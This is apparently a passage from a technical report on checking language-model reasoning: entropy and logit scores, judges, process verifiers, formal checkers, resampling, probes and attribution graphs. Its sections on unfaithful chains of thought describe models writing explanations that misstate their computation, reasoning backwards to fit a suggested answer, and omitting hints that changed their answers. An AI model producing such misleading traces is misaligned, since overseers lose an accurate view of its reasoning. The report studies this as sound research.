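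Models with the same design and training data can therefore reach similar accuracy through different mechanisms. But the ten models' probabilities surely differed in many details, and He and colleagues didn't test whether someone could infer the number of heads from those differences. How much a verifier can learn depends on how much of the output it receives.

### From one score to full logits

A single score at the last token, such as a maximum probability of 0.62, contains no information that specifies a step, layer or attention head. All five black-box scores that Zhao and colleagues tested on single steps are of this kind. Ranges of a score could be matched to faults, with anything below 0.3 indicating a fault in early multiplication, for example, but only if each fault produced its own range.

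Token scores can help locate an error in the text, but the connection is only statistical. In the tests on first wrong sentences, the highest entropy missed at least half of the errors. Even when a score does locate an error in the text, the computation may have failed earlier, because the network computes each token using hidden states from all earlier positions, including those of the question. It may have misrepresented the brackets while processing the question, before it wrote anything. Entropy might then first rise at the word "Multiply" in step 2, and a verifier that flagged this word would have found only where the mistake became visible.

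Full logits at every position carry far more information. The network computes them by multiplying its final hidden state by a fixed matrix. In Llama 3.1 8B, this turns 4,096 numbers into 128,256 logits, so anyone who knows the matrix can normally recover the hidden state from the logits. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) argues that different prompts lead to different hidden states and gives a procedure for recovering the exact text from those states.

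Researchers could test whether full logits separate two particular faults by deliberately producing both faults in the same model, recording the logits and training a classifier to tell the faults apart. Zhao and colleagues' data can't settle the question, because their labels show only whether a step is right or wrong.

Their results do show why a weak score is poor evidence that information is missing. Simple probes trained on the model's hidden activations to recognise wrong arithmetic steps reached an AUROC of only 0.54, compared with 0.765 for energy, which is computed from the logits alone. A probe that read the activations at a step's last token did slightly worse still. If that probe used the final layer, the energy score could be computed exactly from its input, yet it did much worse than energy. A measured AUROC shows only what one method learned, which may be less than the data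 processing inequality allows.

### Replaying the computation

Someone who has the model's weights can fairly object that the text hasn't destroyed any information. As *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains, a network of this type computes the state at each position from the tokens up to that position and nothing else. Running the finished text through the same network once therefore reproduces the states that led to each token, apart from small rounding differences. The random draws during generation are no obstacle, because the tokens record their results. In symbols, if $S$ stands for all the internal states, $x$ for the exact tokens and $\theta$ for the weights, then

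$$H(S \mid x, \theta) = 0$$

which means that no uncertainty about the states remains once the tokens and weights are known.

The objection is correct. A fixed network performs one computation on a given prompt, so it can't both multiply too early and misread the 7 in the same pass. The ambiguity remains because the verifier can't determine from 105 whether the network that produced it multiplies too early or misreads digits.

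Replaying also doesn't violate the data processing inequality, because the inequality's condition doesn't hold when a verifier uses the weights as a second source of information besides the output. Such a verifier isn't a black-box verifier by this report's definition. A company that hosts a model can replay any trace it has stored, but its customers usually have neither the weights nor the exact tokens.

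The deletion method of Wei and colleagues is a limited kind of replay that needs only log-probabilities. A three-sentence question followed by a 40-sentence trace requires 43 extra passes, one for each deleted sentence. A linear regression then estimates how much each sentence affected every later one. For the one-pass version of the running example, this could show which parts of the question made 105 more likely. But the first 7 affects the answer whether the network multiplies it too early or misreads it, so its importance score wouldn't distinguish between these errors.

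A verifier that has the weights still needs a way to interpret the model's internal states. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so replaying a trace of 100 tokens gives about 13 million numbers even if the verifier keeps just one state per layer and position. None of these numbers is labelled with what it represents, such as a misread bracket. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that interpretation can be ambiguous even with complete access to a small network. The network computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many parts of the network each reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and any given part had several valid interpretations.

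Testing whether changing a particular component changes a network's answer is easier than establishing the one true explanation of the network. He and colleagues tested 223 claims about small sets of attention heads in language models of up to 7.6 billion parameters and confirmed 220 of them, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. They also found that informal estimates from 100 prompts supported false claims 38% of the time when the claims were wrong by half a percentage point. Access to the weights makes the third question answerable in principle, but answering it still requires careful experiments.

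### Written steps as a record of the computation

A trace may not provide what a replay would. The model generates its explanation of how it reached an answer as text, and nothing guarantees that this text describes the process that produced the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku used two parallel routes to add 36 and 59. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it got 95, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, separately from learning to add.

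Models also differ in how they add. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three other language models and found that they represent numbers along a helix. They propose that the models add by manipulating this helix. Either method can produce a correct sum, so a correct sum doesn't show which one the model used.

In the example of 36 + 59, the explanation came after a one-word answer, so it doesn't prove that steps written before an answer are unreliable too. Lindsey and colleagues tested calculations in which the model wrote steps first. To find the square root of 0.64, the model actually computed the square root of 64. But when a calculation involved cos(23423), which the model can't work out directly, and the prompt suggested that the final answer was 4, the model worked backwards. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so it wrote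 0.8 for the cosine to make the result 4.

Changing the suggested answer consistently changed the model's result for the cosine but not for the square root. This check needs only text, so outputs can sometimes expose a false derivation when someone knows which part of the prompt to vary. The internal evidence also shows how the model produced the 0.8. Lindsey and colleagues chose these cases with a clear idea of what they would find, so the examples show that such false derivations occur, but not how often.

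### Hints that the trace leaves out

Researchers have measured one kind of omission on a larger scale. They add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is A. If the model then changes its answer to A, they check whether the trace mentions the hint. Chen and colleagues tested six types of hint this way in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in their tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

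Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, and the rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the earlier figure. The difference probably comes more from the measurement than from the model. Young's *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compared three automatic methods on the same 10,276 traces from these models. Matching set phrases gave an overall rate of 74.4%, and adding a panel of language models as judges raised it to 82.6%. Using Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer gave 69.7%.

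The methods differed most on hints that express someone's opinion. Phrase matching with the panel counted 97.3% of these traces as acknowledging the hint, while Claude Sonnet 4 counted 53.9%. Nearly all of these traces mentioned the opinion, but the methods differed on whether the traces presented it as a reason. Rates from different studies are therefore not comparable. Still, even the method with the highest overall rate found no acknowledgement in about one trace in six, although the hint had changed the answer.

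Using a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of a hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only about 28.6% of the final answers, so a customer whose provider hides the reasoning would miss most of these acknowledgements. Customers have no standard set of test results to consult instead. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some but measure and report them differently, and Google DeepMind doesn't systematically include them in its frontier safety reports.

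*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) points out that a model can do well on this test by mentioning every hint and still write other steps that have no effect on its answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), which takes the opposite side, attributes some of the apparent unfaithfulness to incomplete text. An incomplete trace is less worrying than a false one if the steps it contains are real, but it may still omit the cause of the error that a verifier is looking for.

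### When the steps carry the computation

The hints in these tests are so simple that a model can use them without writing anything about them. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues that this explains much of the poor record. METR gave three models mathematics problems that they couldn't solve, along with clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer, while others required work, such as counting the characters in a phrase and adding 4,002. METR also tested which clues the models couldn't decipher without written reasoning.

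When a clue required written reasoning, the models nearly always wrote that reasoning down. Among 21,272 such traces, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue. This standard is more lenient than the one in the hint studies, because a trace passes if it works through the clue's arithmetic without mentioning the clue. It is arguably more useful for checking reasoning, because the steps that produced the answer are there to inspect. By the stricter standard, the models were unreliable even with complex clues. METR's prompts also pushed the models to rely on the clues, which may have made the models mention them more often.

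Question difficulty has a similar effect, even without hints. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its activations partway through a trace. They compared the probes with a second language model that read only the text so far and judged whether it indicated an answer. On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the probes could predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer almost from the start, long before the text revealed it. On the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, the probes started near chance, and their accuracy rose at about the same rate as the second model's. The contrast was less clear in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

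Boppana and colleagues also cut traces off early and had the model answer immediately. This revealed the early commitment on MMLU about as well as the probes did, and it requires only text and the probabilities of the four options. A black-box verifier can therefore detect that a model has settled on an answer while it is still writing as if undecided, provided the verifier is allowed to cut off a trace and have the model continue from there. Neither this method nor probing shows how the network reached the answer.

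A more direct test is to corrupt a written step and see whether the answer changes. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altered one step in a correct trace, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. Gemma-2-9B then answered wrongly in only 3.9% of cases on GSM8K's grade-school problems, but in 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The model could apparently rework the easy problems from the question, but depended more on the steps already written for the harder ones.

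Jia and Mu used different kinds of corruption on the two sets, so they ran further tests to separate the effect of difficulty. Changing numbers led to wrong answers in 64.5% of cases on multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard, about 16 times the rate on GSM8K. They conclude that difficulty matters far more than the kind of corruption. But when they corrupted the same multistep arithmetic in words, for example by confidently asserting a wrong answer, the rate was at most about 24%, so the kind of corruption seems to matter more than they conclude.

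Recovering from a corrupted step also doesn't prove that the original step was useless. A model may rely on a written number when it looks right and recompute it when it looks wrong. This ability could explain some of the conflicting results on model size. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) recounts a 2023 finding by Lanham and colleagues that larger models often depended less on their written reasoning. Bentham and colleagues later found that a corrected version of the measure closely tracked accuracy, so it may have measured ability rather than faithfulness. The 2026 paper itself concludes that larger models follow their steps more.

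Jia and Mu claim only that the text can drive the answer, not that it reflects the internal computation. A model could follow its written steps exactly and still produce each one by a process that the text doesn't describe, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with 36 + 59.

Written steps can still reduce the number of possible faults. When the model in the running example gives only 105, it could plausibly have multiplied too early or misread the 7 as a 5. When it writes 7 \* 14 = 98 and then 98 + 7 = 105, the misreading becomes very unlikely, because the model has copied the 7 correctly and 5 \* 21 appears nowhere. The fault must have affected the choice to multiply in step 2, but the model could have written the same three lines whether or not it had represented the brackets correctly.

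## What to do once an answer has been flagged

Methods for finding the mistake in a flagged answer vary widely in the access and resources they require. It makes sense to start with those that need only the text, which can often locate the first wrong step, and to examine the model's internals only if someone needs to know what caused that error.

| Check | Access needed | Main cost | What it can establish |
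|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model or process verifier | text of the trace | one call per trace or per step | the first wrong step |
| Formal checker | text of the trace and the question | several calls per step, plus a logic solver | whether each translated step follows |
| Resampling from prefixes | ability to continue a partial trace | dozens to thousands of continuations | where in the text the outcome changed |
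| Activation probe | hidden activations | labelled steps for training | how likely a step is to be wrong |
| Attribution graph | weights | trained transcoders, labelled steps, a graph for every step | a candidate cause inside the network |

### Having another model read the steps

A judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to find the first wrong step. A process verifier is a model trained only for this task. It scores each step, and a program reports the first step whose score is below a threshold.

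The usual test for both is *ProcessBench*, whose solutions cover GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level sets. As *Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) explains, a verifier succeeds on a faulty solution only if its first flag is on exactly the step that the experts marked. It succeeds on a correct solution only if it flags nothing. If $a_e$ and $a_c$ are the success rates on faulty and correct solutions, the benchmark's score is their harmonic mean:

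$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_e\,a_c}{a_e + a_c}$$

This differs from the more common F1, which combines precision and recall. A verifier that never flags anything has an $a_c$ of 100% and an $a_e$ of zero, so it scores zero.

Even small judge models locate the faulty step more accurately than a guess based on position alone. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested two models, with 7 and 24 billion parameters, on 200 faulty solutions from GSM8K and 200 from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. The models identified the faulty step 52% and 48.5% of the time on GSM8K, against 19.3% for the best position-based guess, and 33% and 32% of the time on Omni-MATH, against 22.5%.

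Larger judges are more accurate, but the wording of the task affects how often they flag correct solutions. In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 found the first wrong step in 80.7% of the faulty GSM8K solutions when asked directly, but it also flagged 20.7% of the correct ones. The paper's method separates the step where an error becomes visible from the step where it began. With this method, the model found just as many errors and flagged only 4.7% of the correct solutions, which raised F1 from 80 to 87. The separation is useful in cases like the running example, where a judge might flag only the final 105 although the mistake is in step 2.

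Theron tested a newer judge, Claude Opus 5.5, before using it to label the traces in the study of stated confidence. The test used 100 faulty and 100 correct solutions from the GSM8K and MATH parts of *ProcessBench*. The judge named the exact step in 85 of the faulty solutions, came within one step in 94, and passed 97 of the correct ones, for an F1 of about 91. With only 100 faulty solutions, the 95% confidence interval for the 85% runs from roughly 77% to 91%. The judge also had the reference solution, which someone checking a flagged answer usually lacks, so it would probably do worse in ordinary use. Theron also marked the first error by hand in 30 of the study's own traces, without seeing the judge's labels, and the two agreed on the exact step in 28.

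When a judge with these accuracies marks a step as wrong, it is correct far more often than the confidence scores are. Suppose 240 of 1,000 traces contain an error. The judge would mark the faulty step in 204 of them and raise 23 false alarms among the other 760 traces. Even if it marked the wrong location in the other 36 faulty traces, 78% of its marks would be correct, compared with 1.5% to 7% for the energy score when it catches 95% of wrong steps. That precision would also be high enough to justify inserting doubt at the marked step for every model that Theron tested, except Mistral when the prompt includes the instruction to re-examine.

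Process verifiers need much less computation than a large judge, but they depend heavily on their training labels. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) compared verifiers on *ProcessBench* and found that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM was still the strongest overall, because it was trained on a large set of step-level labels. A verifier trained on automatically guessed labels did very poorly. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trained a verifier without step labels and found that it worked better than using the same base model as a judge, especially on more complex problems. Most training has been on mathematics. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a test of logical and scientific reasoning, could include only two open verifiers trained exclusively on other subjects.

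### Harder solutions

A high score on *ProcessBench* doesn't carry over to difficult proofs. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 problems from recent mathematical olympiads. Experts spent more than 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps and marked 42% of them wrong. They rejected any step that relied on an earlier mistake or on a claim without enough support. Most of the problems are open-ended, so a verifier can't rely on recognising the right final number.

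The table gives scores for finding the first wrong step, computed in the same way as the *ProcessBench* F1.

| Verifier | Score on *Hard2Verify* |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 37.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.5 |

The Qwen verifier had scored 78.3 on *ProcessBench*. Llama scored near zero because it passed almost every solution. Its score and its balanced accuracy of 49.4% together imply that it passed about 98% of the correct solutions and located the error in about 1% of the faulty ones. Pandit and colleagues found the same tendency in weaker verifiers generally.

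These results date from October 2025, and current models would probably do better. In May 2026, *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* found that GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, caught around 90% of the wrong steps in *Hard2Verify* when used as a plain judge. This figure isn't comparable with GPT-5's 69.7, because it ignores false alarms and counts every wrong step instead of only the first. On a set of longer mathematical papers, the plain judge missed considerably more errors than the paper's own method did.

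### Using entropy to direct the judge

Entropy is too unreliable to locate errors alone, but it can suggest where a judge should look. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MedEvo*, use it this way to repair wrong answers to questions about medical images. For each step $k$ they combine the mean entropy of its tokens with the 90th percentile:

$$E_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\overline{H}_k + \tfrac{1}{2}\,Q_{0.9}(H_k)$$

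The percentile keeps a few uncertain words from being hidden by the average. A program also computes how far $E_k$ exceeds its average over up to three preceding steps. It rescales both numbers to run from 0 to 1 within the trace, adds them, and picks the step with the highest sum. It then directs the judge, GPT-5.6-sol, to that step and its two neighbours. The judge also receives the images, the question and the rest of the trace, but not the right answer, and decides whether there is an error and where.

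The share of wrong steps rose from 16.2% in the lowest range of entropy to 64.1% in the highest, so entropy is a useful hint. But a judge that skipped the low-entropy steps would still miss errors, since about one in six of those steps was wrong. With the hint, the share of attempted repairs that passed all the checks rose from 19.8% to 25.2% for one attempt and from 35.8% to 40.9% for eight. Human reviewers accepted 84.5% of the points from which the model restarted, but they reviewed only traces that the method had repaired.

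Locating the error also makes it easier to repair. When the model kept the steps before the error and continued with a generic hint, it repaired 64.5% of its failures. A hint matched to the type of error raised this to 71.8%. When it had a hint but rewrote the whole answer, it repaired 57.8%.

### Translating steps into logic

A formal checker replaces the judge's opinion with a proof where it can. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to translate each reasoning step into a logical formula. A solver, a program that determines whether one formula follows from others, then compares the step with everything established so far. The checker passes the step if it follows and reports a contradiction if its negation follows.

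Often the solver can neither prove nor disprove a step because the trace omits a premise. For example, "Charlie was born in 2005" doesn't imply that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 without a rule relating age to birth year. The language model looks for missing premises in the question, any source document and common sense, and the solver tries again. The checker labels a step "ungrounded" if it still doesn't follow and "untranslatable" if the model can't express it in logic.

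The table gives results in per cent for answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The last column follows from the paper's other figures.

| Questions | Traces that passed | Right answers overall | Right answers among passes | Right answers among failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (ProofWriter) | 45.2 | 75.8 | 94.1 | 61 |
| Tax law (SARA) | 15.2 | 80.0 | 87.0 | 79 |
| Biomedicine (BioASQ) | 25.3 | 81.4 | 84.3 | 80 |

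Passing the check is good evidence that an answer is right for logic puzzles, and weaker evidence elsewhere. In law and biomedicine, failing the check is only weak evidence that the answer is wrong, because traces that failed reached the right answer almost as often as traces in general. Some of those traces may have had real flaws in their reasoning, but others may have failed because of a poor translation or a premise that the model didn't find.

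The result also depends on what the translation includes. Every equation in the running example is true, so the solver can catch the error in step 2 only if the translation also includes the claim that 98 + 7 is what remains of the original expression. Otherwise the solver would reject only the final claim that the expression equals 105.

### Resampling from successive prefixes

A judge compares a step with the rules of the subject. Resampling measures what the step did to the model's chances. A program cuts the trace after step $k$, has the same model finish it $N$ times, and records the share of continuations that reach the right answer:

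$$\hat{V}_k = \frac{\text{number of right final answers}}{N}$$

Suppose the model in the running example makes 20 attempts from each of three starting points. It reaches the right answer, 147, six times from the question alone, six times from the end of step 1 and never from the end of step 2. Its chance of success fell at step 2, but it may still be able to reach 147 from there, since no successes in 20 attempts is compatible with a true chance of up to 14%.

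Doing this for every prefix of a 40-step trace, with 20 continuations each, generates about as much text as 410 complete traces. If the chance of success falls only once, a program can test the middle of the trace first and then keep halving the part that contains the fall, which takes at most about 120 continuations. Either way, someone has to know the right answer, and the model has to accept a partial trace as its starting point. The second requirement rules out hosted models that hide their reasoning.

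The chance of success doesn't have to fall at the first wrong step, since 231 of Theron's 2,017 traces with an error still reached the right answer. It can also fall at a valid step, if that step starts an approach that the model can't complete. Pandit and colleagues criticise process verifiers on similar grounds, for measuring whether a step could lead to a right answer instead of whether the step is correct.

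Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, resample at every token, without needing the right answer. They had GPT-3.5 answer 30 questions from each of seven tasks. At each position $t$ they tried up to ten alternative tokens with a probability of at least 5%, and sampled 30 continuations from each. They then averaged the resulting distributions of final answers:

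$$o_t = \sum_w p(w \mid x_{<t})\; o_{t,w}$$

Here $o_{t,w}$ is the distribution of final answers when the next token is $w$. A forking token is one where choosing a different token leads to very different answers. A statistical test detected at least one abrupt change in $o_t$ for 27% of the GSM8K answers, 63% of the answers to a letter-joining task and none of the answers to a coin-flipping task.

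One question required identifying an American actress born on 19 June 1972. Until the 34th token, most continuations ended in the correct answer, Robin Tunney. Then the model wrote "Mia", the start of Mia Sara, who was born on the same day in 1967, and nearly all continuations ended in that wrong answer. Confidence in the final answer was about 40% at the first token and nearly 100% at the last, so a score read only at the end would not have shown the earlier uncertainty. Other tokens that changed the likely answer had no obvious meaning. In a GSM8K problem, the likely answer depended on whether the model opened a bracket to add an unnecessary detail.

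Entropy can't replace this test because, as *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) points out, it is also high at harmless choices, such as between "company" and "company's". But the test is expensive. Bigelow and colleagues used about a million tokens per answer, or $2 at GPT-3.5's prices, and Wen and colleagues consider the method's cost prohibitive. The deletion method of Wei and colleagues needs far less computation, but it doesn't measure how a step changed the chance of a right answer.

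### What recoverable failures say about the cause

Zhu and colleagues took reasoning traces from their 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and resampled from the last valid segment before each error. In more than 20% of the failed traces, at least one new continuation reached the right answer. They infer that a workable path was still available in such cases, and that the error came from the particular continuation the model took.

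That share depends on the number of attempts. If every failure had a 5% chance of recovery per attempt, 40% of the failures would count as recoverable after ten attempts and 92% after fifty. For the failures that didn't recover, the test can't show whether the model lacks the necessary ability or needed more attempts.

Recovery also doesn't show why the network gave the wrong path so much probability. Continuations from the same prefix start from the same computation and differ only in the random draw of the next token. A recoverable failure therefore shows only that the network had left some probability on a path to the right answer and that the draw mattered. In the running example, resampling couldn't distinguish a misrepresented bracket from a general tendency to multiply after adding.

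### Reading hidden activations

Someone with access to the model's activations can train a probe to judge whether a reasoning step is true. In *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hu and Hong (2026) built examples of a question, the steps so far, and a true or false next step. They trained a separate probe on each attention head's activations at the last token. The best probes were up to 85% accurate, and the most useful heads were mostly in the middle layers.

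The 85% figure looks much better than the AUROC of 0.54 that Zhao and colleagues got from probes on arithmetic steps, but it is somewhat inflated because it comes from the best of many heads. The tasks also differ. One of the false steps stated that coral polyps photosynthesise, which conflicts with facts the model may have learned in training, whereas the step 7 \* 14 = 98 conflicts only with the structure of the question.

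In a post on the Alignment Forum, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared probes with GPT-5.2 reading the trace. One of their nine tasks was to predict whether Qwen3-32B would stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. They labelled each partial trace by resampling it 50 times, since a single continuation may be unrepresentative. The probes reached AUROCs above 0.90 even when trained on other kinds of question, while GPT-5.2 did worse than random guessing. But a simple classifier based on word frequencies in the trace was also among the best methods across the main tasks. Training on labelled examples, which doesn't require activations, therefore probably explains part of the advantage. Most of the tasks concerned a model's later behaviour or the effects of an intervention, not wrong steps.

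A probe may give a more accurate score than one computed from the logits, but it doesn't identify the part of the network that caused the error.

### Building attribution graphs

The white-box method of Zhao and colleagues comes closer to the cause. It has four stages:

1. **Replace modules.** The researchers substitute a transcoder for the multilayer perceptron in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a module that transforms the activations at each position. Each transcoder has 131,072 features, of which at most 128 are active at once.
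2. **Draw a graph.** At the last token of a step, an algorithm works backwards from the likeliest next tokens to the features and input tokens that influenced them. The links carry weights for the strength of each influence.
3. **Summarise it.** A program keeps the parts that account for about 80% of the influence and computes statistics, such as the number of active features, how strong they are, which layers they are in and how densely they are connected.
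4. **Classify the step.** A classifier trained on labelled steps uses these statistics to estimate whether the step is wrong.

| Steps | AUROC | FPR@95 | Right flags when catching 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.759 | 79% | 0.2% |
| Arithmetic | 0.925 | 37% | 3% |
| GSM8K | 0.702 | 80% | 8% |

The method beat every black-box and gray-box score in the study on all three sets, by the widest margin on arithmetic. Even on arithmetic, at the threshold that catches 95% of errors, only about 3% of the steps it flags are actually wrong, because errors make up just 1.2% of the labelled steps. The last column can be calculated from the false positive rates and the shares of wrong steps.

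What the classifier detects is less clear. Zhao and colleagues describe the differences between right and wrong steps as structural fingerprints, but leaving out the statistics on the graph's structure lowered the arithmetic AUROC least, to 0.909. Leaving out those on the strength and influence of individual features lowered it to 0.883. The classifier also uses the top token's probability and the entropy, which are black-box scores.

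A further test drew the graph at the end of the previous step, before the model had started writing the step being checked. The AUROC was still 0.860 on arithmetic, and on GSM8K it was 0.703, the same as with the later graph. These earlier graphs can't reflect anything that went wrong while the model was writing the step. They may reflect a plan that was already faulty, or a situation in which errors are likely, such as a complicated remaining expression. Difficulty doesn't fully explain the arithmetic result, since the method kept its advantage when the researchers compared only expressions of the same length.

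### Transfer and cost

The classifier works well only on the kind of problem it was trained on. When it was trained on arithmetic alone, its AUROC on GSM8K was 0.570, below the 0.626 of the energy score, which needs no training. When it was trained on Boolean expressions, its AUROC on GSM8K was 0.444, worse than guessing. A classifier trained on all three sets reached 0.905 on arithmetic and 0.706 on GSM8K, but these results don't show how well it would do on a fourth kind of problem.

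Someone therefore has to label steps for each new use, and errors in the labels will affect both training and testing. The GSM8K labels came from Llama 3.3 70B. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* tested the same model as a direct judge, and it found the first wrong step in only 68.6% of the faulty GSM8K solutions.

The researchers estimate that the method also takes orders of magnitude more computing resources than black-box or gray-box checks. They trained the transcoders on text from a set of 10 billion tokens, using 32 high-end processors, and each new step needs its own graph. They tested the method on a single model with 8 billion parameters that wasn't trained to reason at length, so the study doesn't show whether the same patterns appear in larger models or in long traces with backtracking.

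### Changing one feature

The classifier's output doesn't identify the cause of an error, so in the running example Zhao and colleagues had to inspect the graph of step 2 to find the feature to suppress. The statistic that contributed most to the classifier's flag was an unusually high activation in a late layer, which led them to feature 91814, a multiplication feature in the last layer. They then ran the model again up to the point of failure and set this feature to zero. The model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 as its second step, then 7 \* 21 = 147.

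This experiment gives evidence about the model's computation that no confidence score provides. Given the same text, the model multiplied too early when the feature was active and added when it was not, so the feature's activity contributed to the error. But the last layer is so close to the output that a feature there that promotes multiplication may do little more than raise the probability of the word "Multiply". Blocking that word might have had the same effect. The experiment also doesn't show why the feature was so active, so we don't know whether the network had misrepresented the brackets in an earlier layer.

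The second repair concerned the expression (-(5+(4\*9))). The model correctly reached 41 inside the brackets but then computed −1 − 41 = −42 instead of −41. The researchers suspected it had failed to treat the minus sign as multiplication by −1, so they did the opposite of the first repair and strengthened a multiplication feature just before the faulty step. The model then wrote −1 \* 41 = −41.

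In both cases, people who knew the right answer chose which feature to change and whether to turn it up or down. Two such successes show that this kind of repair is possible, but not how often it works. They also changed the version of the model with transcoders, which only approximates the original. Zhao and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and not a general solution. A stronger test would fix the rule for choosing the feature in advance, apply it to several hundred wrong steps and as many correct ones, and count the errors it repaired and the correct steps it spoiled.
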